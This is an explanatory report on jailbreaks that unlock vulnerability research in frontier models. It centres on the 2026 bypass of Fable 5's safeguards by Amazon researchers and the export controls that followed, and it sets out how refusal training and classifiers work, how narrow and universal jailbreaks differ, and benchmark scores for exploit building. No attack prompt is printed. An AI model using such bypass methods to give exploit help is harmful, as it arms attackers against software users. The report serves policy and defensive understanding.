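# Jailbreaks that unlock vulnerability research in frontier AI models, and whether withdrawing one model reduces the risk

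## What is a jailbreak, and why is vulnerability research dual-use?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the measures its developer takes to stop it from giving dangerous help. Jailbreaks have become a concern for computer security because the most capable models, called frontier models, can find flaws in software and write code that uses those flaws to break in. This help is dual-use because defenders want it to repair the flaws and attackers want it to exploit them. Developers try to help defenders and block attackers, and a jailbreak gets around some of those blocks.

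In June 2026 the US government put export controls on two models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after a report of a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic then suspended both models for all users (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The episode left open how large the risk from such jailbreaks is and whether withdrawing one model lowers it while other capable models stay available.

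### One flaw, from discovery to repair

In an invented example, many websites use the same free program to shrink the photos that visitors upload. The program reads each photo's size from the file without checking that it is correct. For years, nobody notices that a file with a false size makes the program write data into memory that belongs to something else.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. The formal definition in *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page from the US standards agency NIST, also covers hardware. It requires that exploiting the weakness harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means that an intruder reads data, alters data or stops the system from working.

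CERT/CC is a centre that helps researchers and software makers deal with each other. Its guide *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the handling of a flaw into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. In the invented case, discovery begins when a researcher reads the program's code and suspects that a check is missing. She tests her own copy with a specially made picture, and it crashes. The picture is a proof of concept, a demonstration that the flaw is real and can be triggered on demand.

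AI models look for vulnerabilities in much the same way. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier Anthropic model reads a program's code, guesses where it might fail, runs the program to test those guesses and writes a report. A second run of the model filters out trivial findings. Human specialists then check the most severe of the remaining findings before Anthropic tells the people who maintain the program.

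The researcher now reports the flaw. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with the National Security Agency and partners in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, advises software makers to acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two to three business days, then judge how serious the flaw is and develop a fix. Here the fix is a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. It consists of a few lines that compare the picture's stated size with its real size. The guide also advises software makers to look for the same kind of mistake elsewhere in their products.

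Once the patch is ready, the maintainers publish a notice. The flaw receives an identifier in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue, so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. Everyone involved keeps the flaw secret until the notice is published, but CISA warns against keeping it secret for long, because an attacker may find it independently and each additional party who knows of it may leak it.

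After a patch is published, each website remains vulnerable until it installs the patch. Security specialists call this period the patch gap. Most cyberattacks target known vulnerabilities that companies have yet to patch, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

Defenders used to have weeks to patch an "N-day", a flaw that is already public, before attackers exploited it. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the relevant patch, and a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 N-days. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures and reports that Mythos Preview, a frontier model, produced its first working exploit from past Firefox fixes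 in just under an hour. The browser release containing that fix had come out 18 days after the fix became public. The test ran on Firefox's JavaScript engine alone, without the rest of the browser's defences, and a real attack needs other steps, so a whole campaign would take longer than an hour. Even so, producing an exploit this quickly removes most of the delay that defenders had relied on.

### Where the defender's work and the attacker's part

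Up to the crash, we can't tell from the researcher's work whether she is a defender or an attacker, because an attacker would read the same code, suspect the same missing check and make much the same picture file. Security people call such work dual-use, meaning it is useful for both protection and harm.

The defender reports the crash to the maintainers, while the attacker tries to turn it into an exploit. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability to make a system do what the attacker wants, such as hand over the photographs or run the attacker's own programs. Building one takes further work, and the attempt often fails. Carlini and colleagues report a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, where a malformed video makes the program crash, but they thought it would be hard to turn that crash into a working exploit.

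The same gap appears in tests of models. Across 18 Firefox patches, Xiao and colleagues got proofs of concept from Mythos Preview for 14 and working exploits for 8. For Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model, the figures were 11 and 2. The models differed more in exploiting flaws than in triggering them. That fits the account in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, where Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say Anthropic had worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn vulnerabilities into parts of an exploit and join those parts into a complete attack.

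Defenders build exploits too, so a rule that blocked exploits and allowed everything before them would also block legitimate work. Companies hire testers to break into their networks and report how they did it, and a maintainer who doubts that a crash matters may want to see it exploited. The CISA guide accepts some exploitation by outside researchers, but only the minimum needed to confirm the flaw, and it suggests that software makers forbid them to plant malware or copy data. Anthropic, in its account of what Fable 5 should block, lists exploit development among activities that are both potentially very harmful and part of security professionals' daily work. On this account, legitimacy depends on who does the work and under what authorisation, but a chat request is poor evidence of either.

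Anthropic sorts requests by whether attackers or defenders gain more from them. It blocks exploit building in Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting access to known good actors. It intends to allow ordinary vulnerability finding, though its safeguards still block a large fraction of these requests as a precaution. It also blocks searches for flaws that other widely available models could not find. This approach draws on a long-held view in the security community that vulnerability reports help defenders, who learn what to fix, more than they help attackers.

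That view is probably right when somebody fixes the flaw, but it is less certain when models find flaws faster than people can repair them. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic's team had found with Mythos Preview. They expect powerful models to favour defenders in the long run, but say attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release the models carelessly.

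### What a model can do and what it will do

A model that doesn't write an exploit when asked may lack the ability, or its developer may have set it up to refuse. The two cases can look the same to a user.

A model's abilities lie in its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Developers then add safeguards. The two most relevant here are further training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests, and a classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous.

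Neither the classifier nor refusal training removes the ability. The classifier leaves the main model's weights unchanged. Refusal training changes them, but apparently not very deeply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, cites arguments by Jain and colleagues that such training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses existing capabilities without removing them.

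A developer could instead try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. The same review describes fairly small models whose makers limited what they learned in their initial training. These models stayed resistant even after researchers trained them further on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. It is doubtful that this would work for software flaws. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software. According to Carlini and colleagues, the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. A developer who wanted a model that couldn't write exploits might well have to give up much of its programming ability too.

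Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show the difference between ability and permitted behaviour unusually clearly, because they are two configurations of one model. Anthropic released both on June 9, 2026, and the accompanying technical report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), describes them as having the same weights. Fable 5 is the public configuration, with extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. When its classifiers flag a request, on most interfaces Opus 4.8 answers instead (a "fallback"). Mythos 5 has its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and at launch it went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic has since widened access to Mythos 5, and it also released the model's September successor in two configurations.

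In one of the system card's tests, which required turning known Firefox crashes into working exploits, Mythos 5 with safeguards off succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), while Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%. For its launch post, Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests on Fable 5 in a mode that blocks flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 made no progress on the tasks. The system card gives no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5 with the fallback to Opus 4.8 on, explaining that its classifiers fire so consistently in these tests that its performance is nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. Someone who asks Fable 5 for an exploit without a jailbreak should therefore get help at roughly the 8.8% level, and an attacker would use a jailbreak to try to reach the 88.4% that the service's main model is capable of.

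### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one behaviour or task, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful tasks. Anthropic also distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which get the model to do something probably harmless that classifiers had blocked as a precaution.

Suppose an attacker has a narrow jailbreak that makes a model point out the missing check in the photograph program. He still needs an exploit, a list of websites that run the old version, a way to deliver his file and a way to avoid detection. If the model refuses to help with these, he must do each of them himself or find another jailbreak for it. With a universal jailbreak, he can ask for help at every stage, then use the same technique on a different program. Anthropic treats broad jailbreaks as worse because they are more likely to cover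 every step when harm depends on several, and because they let an attacker repeat the attack against many targets.

A narrow jailbreak can still be severe. If it only unblocks the discovery of an unknown, critical flaw in very widely used software, someone able to exploit that flaw could do a lot of damage with a single answer. Anthropic's draft scheme for grading jailbreaks allows for such cases, although the company expects most narrow jailbreaks to be of low to moderate severity.

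Researchers who test safeguards use "universal" in a related but more exact sense. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), an Anthropic paper on defending models with classifiers, defines universal jailbreaks as prompting strategies that systematically bypass safeguards and let users carry out harmful processes that need many exchanges with the model, such as making illegal substances at scale. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, uses the same definition. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) compares such a jailbreak to a recipe that repeatedly yields accurate harmful information, and distinguishes it from a model saying something toxic once.

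To test for a universal jailbreak, researchers need a list of forbidden questions and a threshold for success, and both have varied. Sharma and colleagues required an attack to obtain answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's on most of the target questions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that no attack on a later version of the defence had obtained comparably detailed answers to all eight questions. That result would still hold if an attack obtained such answers to seven of the eight, even if those seven were all an attacker needed.

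## What happened when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn in June 2026?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and disabled both on the evening of June 12, after the US Commerce Department restricted them. Selected US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26. The department lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

### From release to shutdown

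A week before the release, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for AI developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before launch. Fox Business reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case. Relations were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

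Even so, Anthropic seems to have expected no trouble over the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested the new model that week. Its researchers found a way past the safeguards and promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than half a dozen people on the various sides. It isn't clear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report in which an unnamed source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

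Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday, June 11, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Anthropic's Mythos models. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and also warned him more broadly about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

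An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details beyond the words "national security threat". Anthropic left them up. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

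The letter barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to either model without a licence. The order did not cover Americans, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

### What the Amazon report contains

Amazon's researchers gave the model code with vulnerabilities that were either publicly known or deliberately planted, and asked it to repair the code. The model identified a number of the vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The report discusses no new vulnerabilities in real software.

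These facts come from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. Anthropic showed Moussouris the report privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) reports that Amazon would not confirm to the newspaper that it had done the testing. Moussouris is well qualified, and nobody seems to have contradicted her description of the tests, but the evidence is limited because the public knows the report through the company it embarrassed and a reader that company chose.

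Anthropic's own description also changed. Its first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), mentions only that the technique identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The exploit demonstration first appears in the company's June 30 post. There was only one, and every other model Anthropic tried could reproduce it. Still, exploit building is what Anthropic most wants Fable 5 to refuse, so the first statement left out the part of the report that looked worst.

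Moussouris denies that the finding was a jailbreak. She argues that defenders need to ask a model to repair code, explain the repair and write tests that confirm it works, and that the researchers' requests were of this kind. Anthropic calls the technique a bypass because its safeguards were supposed to block the behaviour as a precaution. Both consider the work routine defence, but Moussouris objects to the idea that a safeguard should block it.

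### Two accounts of the decision

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and the administration's former AI "czar", gave the government's version on social media the next day. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that Fable 5's guardrails could fail. According to Sacks, the administration then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Sacks likened what the jailbreak unlocked to a working cyber weapon and called the export controls a reluctant last resort.

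Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5, so if its guardrails fail, the public can use Mythos's abilities. Reports differed on how far the guardrails had failed. Axios' sources said that Amazon had reached "portions" of the Mythos model, while Fox Business, citing administration officials, reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities.

Anthropic called the bypass narrow and minor. It said that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a bypass, and that testers had not found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. It also argued that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, and that the industry would have to stop releasing new models if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall.

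The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the jailbreak exposed. The officials quoted by Axios and Fox Business give no example of Mythos-level work done through it, and neither does Moussouris's description. After the controls ended, Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own unit for testing AI models, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. We know of that verdict only through Anthropic, but it would be an odd one if the old safeguards had just failed completely.

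Anthropic was judging the finding, but the government may have been judging the model itself. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not the same kind of threat because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Someone worried mainly about what a model could do without its guardrails can reasonably treat one jailbreak as a warning of others, even if it has unlocked only trivial things so far.

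The sides also disagree about Anthropic's conduct. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness", and a source familiar with the calls said it had dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Parts of these accounts are compatible. Anthropic did not withdraw the models when officials asked, since they stayed up until the letter came. Whether it also refused to fix them depends on whether anyone had told it what to fix. In its statement that evening, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

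In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. When pressed on who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. If CAISI did assess Fable 5 before June 12, its findings would settle much of the dispute, but none came out at the hearing.

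### Did suspected Chinese access play a part?

On June 13, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the government had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti relied on one unnamed person for this claim and could not establish which group it was or how it had gained access. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. Nolan wrote the next day that the government suspected the group of using Amazon's jailbreak. Albergotti's article, as updated on the evening of June 13, does not connect the group to that jailbreak.

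Later reporting gave a more ordinary explanation. Anthropic had been adding organisations to Project Glasswing. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, say the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. WIRED identified it as SK Telecom, the country's largest wireless carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom denies any such ties.

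Anthropic cut off SK Telecom's access at the government's request days before the export controls, so the controls were not needed to remove the company. AI News' *The Korean telecom giant at the center of Anthropic's Mythos controversy* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic also called the two matters separate and said the June 12 letter does not mention SK Telecom.

The affair may still have made officials more willing to act. According to the Post, it damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic, and the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, Amazon's report gave the government an opportunity to take a step that part of it already wanted. This account is more plausible than the claim that Chinese hackers had broken into Mythos, for which the only public evidence is still one anonymous remark.

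### What would end the controls?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter set no condition for lifting the controls. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes it as requiring a licence for each export "until further notice". The letter explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but Bloomberg found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, which also saw the letter, understood the reason to be a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The letter cited a regulation about that risk but did not explain what those services might do with Fable 5, or what Anthropic could change to reassure the department.

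An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Sacks suggested a different condition, that Anthropic fix the jailbreak. Anthropic could work on a fix, but it could do little about the government's computers. Herrera and Nolan mention press reports of a third demand, for guardrails that nobody can bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible at present.

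Members of Congress also lacked information about the licence requirement. In a June 18 letter (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick what criteria would end it and who would decide.

### The legal instrument

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally controls exports through published rules that apply to everyone. An is-informed letter takes effect without the public comment period that usually comes with a new rule. The bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but this one covered every foreign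 person in the world.

The restriction applied inside the United States through a rule on "deemed exports", which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents are exempt. A chip exporter can comply by checking its few large customers, but Anthropic would have had to sort a very large number of users by immigration status within hours. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom it might have needed for the repair.

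Lawyers mainly doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users receive only answers to their prompts, never the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the underlying technology is not transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the bureau lacks that power now.

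The government could reply by pointing to "distillation", which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. If a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough answers, access begins to look like a transfer of technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this reply weak because the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs, even though people can, with difficulty, work backwards from them to the source code.

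The military intelligence regulation raised a separate doubt because it concerns a set of named countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for requiring a licence for everyone abroad, including allies, on that basis.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic and thought the legal basis was at least plausible. The weights are clearly technology, and some of the model's answers might be too, if they contain information needed to build controlled cyber tools. But a control on the weights alone would hardly affect customers, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. A control aimed at dangerous answers would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters fail to stop those answers. On this view, the legality of the order depends partly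 on how well the safeguards work, which the two sides already disputed.

Legion, a company that makes technology for lawsuits, had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It sued the government on June 23, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The department lifted the controls a week later.

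### The return of the models

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met officials almost daily. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint method for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks are. That method later developed into a proposed severity scale.

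Mythos 5 came back first. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that these were more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could also use it. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of partners at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and the restrictions on Fable 5 remained.

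Mythos 5, the less guarded model, was released first. Its users can get cybersecurity help without a jailbreak, so fixing the jailbreak would have made no difference to it. Mythos 5 is protected by restricting who may use it, and an approved list gave the government control over that restriction. Fable 5 is open to anyone, so its return depended on confidence in the safeguards.

Lutnick's letter of June 30 lifted the licence requirement for both models. In return, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. None of these commitments sets a measurable standard for a safeguard. Lutnick also reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its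 commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the letter defines no criteria for doing so and promises no notice, hearing or appeal.

Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1. More than a month later, the government's threshold for acting was still unclear. In a letter dated August 3, five senators asked the administration how it would distinguish isolated jailbreaks and fixable weaknesses from capabilities that pose an unacceptable risk (U.S. Senate, 2026).

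### The repair

Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour described in Amazon's report, because a model has to recognise what is wrong with code to repair it. She wrote that any attempt to do so would only make the model worse for defenders.

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour described in the report. The company says the classifier stops that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it does not mean that Fable 5 now resists 99% of jailbreaks. A different approach to the same task might succeed more or less often.

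Moussouris was right about the drawback. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. The company says it will refine the classifier to reduce these errors.

Blocked requests still fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found in the work Amazon reported, and can produce the same exploit demonstration. The repair closes a gap in Fable 5's safeguards, but it probably does little to stop someone from getting the help described in the report.

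## What can the model do with its safeguards off, and does a jailbreak unlock all of it?

On harder tasks than the ones Amazon reported, an attacker might get much more from a jailbroken Fable 5 than from Opus 4.8. The most a jailbreak could unlock is what the model behind Fable 5 can do without safeguards. Anthropic measured this before the launch by running Mythos 5 with its safeguards off on four tests and comparing it with Opus 4.8. Anthropic built one test itself and one with Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and took the other two from outside researchers. It ran all four, so these are a developer's scores for its own models.

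### From triggering a flaw to taking control

CyberGym measures whether a model can reproduce a known flaw. In each of 1,507 tasks, the model gets a general description of a flaw in an open-source program and has one try at triggering it. Mythos 5 succeeded in 83.8% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 in 78.1%. Mythos 5 made 99.4% of the programs crash and Opus 4.8 made 95.7% crash, though not always through the described flaw.

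The model gets less help in the OSS-Fuzz test, which is named after a Google project that continuously feeds malformed data to widely used open-source programs to see what breaks. Anthropic chose about 830 places across 228 projects where such data can enter a program and where it knew a crash was possible. The model gets a fully patched version of the program and no hint about where to look. It must find a flaw and take it as far as it can through five levels.

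The lowest level is a crash. The second is a "write primitive", which lets the attacker make the program write data to memory where it shouldn't, as the photo program did in the earlier example. The next two levels give the attacker more control over where the data goes and what it contains. At the top level, the attacker controls which instructions the program runs next. Mythos 5 caused at least a crash on 80.0% of targets, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8, and achieved a write primitive or better on 32.4%, compared with 18.2%. Mythos 5 reached the top level on 13 targets, while Opus 4.8 never got past the third level and reached that only once.

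ExploitBench, which Lee and Brumley published in 2026, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities that are already public. All are in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs on web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, which is roughly what an attacker has during the patch gap. V8's usual memory defences are on. The model can earn up to 16 "flags" for each vulnerability, one for each stage from reaching the flawed code to running code of its own choosing. Software checks the flags and repeats the exploit with the memory laid out differently, so a memorised address doesn't count.

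Mythos 5 earned 10.75 flags on average and Opus 4.8 earned 5.56. The Mythos 5 figure comes from runs in which the testers' software prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early. Without that prompt, Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 flags and still ran its own code on more than half of the 41 vulnerabilities.

The Firefox 147 test, where Mythos 5 scored 88.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 8.8%, starts at an even later stage. Anthropic supplies crashes that an older model, Opus 4.6, had already found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, sorted into 50 groups, and allows five attempts per group. The model has to work out which crashes are useful, pick one and build an exploit that copies a secret file. It can copy the file only by running its own code. It gets half credit for controlling a register, one of the small storage locations that a processor works from. Like the test by Xiao and colleagues, this one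 leaves out the browser's other defences.

| Test | Measure | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Triggers the described flaw | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Any memory crash | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Write primitive or better | 18.2% | 31.1% | 32.4% |
| ExploitBench | Average flags, out of 16 | 5.56 | 9.90 | 10.75 |
| Firefox 147 | Working exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

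### The gap is in the last steps

Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 grows as tasks get closer to a working attack. It is about 7% better at triggering a known flaw, nearly twice as good on ExploitBench, and ten times as good at finishing a Firefox exploit. Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern with Firefox patches.

Some of this comes from how the tests work. A test can't separate two models well when both score near the top, and Anthropic dropped CyberGym by September because it had become too easy for its models. The Firefox figure has the opposite problem, since it counts only finished exploits. Opus 4.8 often gained control of a register but failed to turn that into running code, so 8.8% makes the model look further from an exploit than it was.

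Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, gives a cleaner comparison. On the same Firefox test, it earned at least half credit in 87.2% of attempts, almost the same as Mythos 5's 90.0%, but finished the exploit in only 52.4%. Among attempts that earned at least half credit, Mythos 5 nearly always finished the exploit, while Opus 5 failed about four times in ten. The OSS-Fuzz test gave a similar result. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs, but Falls Short* reports that Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but well behind at exploiting them.

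How much a jailbreak helps an attacker therefore depends on which task it unblocks. He gains a lot if it gets Fable 5 to turn crashes into exploits. He gains little if it only gets the model to reproduce or explain known flaws, because Opus 4.8 can help with that almost as well. Most of what Amazon reported was this second kind of help.

Many jailbreaks will fall somewhere between, for example by producing a proof of concept but no exploit. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much a proof of concept helps in building an exploit. Three security experts graded proofs of concept from 1 (shows only that the flaw can be reached) to 4 (almost ready to use in an attack). Two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro, then tried to build exploits with and without the proofs of concept.

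At grade 4, having the answer raised DeepSeek's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27 and MiMo's from 21 to 26. At grade 3, DeepSeek went from 14 to 17 out of 24 and MiMo from 11 to 18. For nine of the grade 1 tasks, neither model built a working exploit. The grade 4 result is expected, because a proof of concept at that grade is by definition nearly an exploit. The grade 3 result matters more because it suggests that a jailbreak can help an attacker substantially without producing a finished exploit. It is hard to predict which answers will help this much. When Saebo and colleagues compared their experts' grades in pairs, the two grades matched only about half the time.

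### Attacks on simulated networks

An intruder attacking an organisation also has to move between machines, collect passwords and reach what he came for. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with common real-world weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. Earlier in the year, the institute reported a significant improvement on these multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

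For the launch of Mythos 5, the institute tested early versions of the model on three ranges and shared its findings with Anthropic. The first, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network. An attack on it requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to gentic.news. Mythos 5 completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview.

"Doing Life" is a similar network with some basic protection. Every machine runs antivirus software, older, less secure protocols are disabled, and computers must sign their traffic so that nobody can alter it in transit. No model has finished this range. The best attempts reached step 21 of 23. Mythos 5 reached that step more consistently than any other model, although Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average.

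The third range, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, but Mythos 5 never did, although it is the stronger model on Anthropic's own tests. With so few attempts, chance may explain the difference. The institute drew no strong conclusion from this range about attacks on industrial equipment.

It did conclude that Mythos 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it is already inside them. The testers give the model a starting point and an objective, so it doesn't have to choose a victim or break in from outside. The ranges are small, and nobody responds to the alarms they record, so a clumsy attack does as well as a stealthy one. The Decoder reported that when the institute tested Mythos Preview in April, it said it would move on to hardened networks with live monitoring and real-time response. "Doing Life"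 has some of the hardening, but still nobody who responds. But the institute thinks models would probably do better with more time, so the scores are not an upper limit.

Anthropic also classifies Mythos 5 fairly cautiously, placing it in the lower of its two risk tiers for cyberattacks. Models in that tier can give real technical help but still need people to complete a large operation. A model in the higher tier could run whole operations alone and develop new methods of attack as it went.

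We learn less about the value of a jailbreak from these results than from the four tests. The institute compared Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview and with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model it had tested. Mythos 5 did better than GPT-5.5 on expert-level tasks. The institute gave no score for Opus 4.8, the model that Fable 5 falls back to, so we can't tell how far an attacker using Opus 4.8 would get through the same networks.

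### Newer models

These scores are from June 2026, and both sides of the comparison have changed since. In April, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 built a working Firefox exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. By September, Anthropic had a score of 98.0% for Mythos 5.1 on the Firefox 147 test, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

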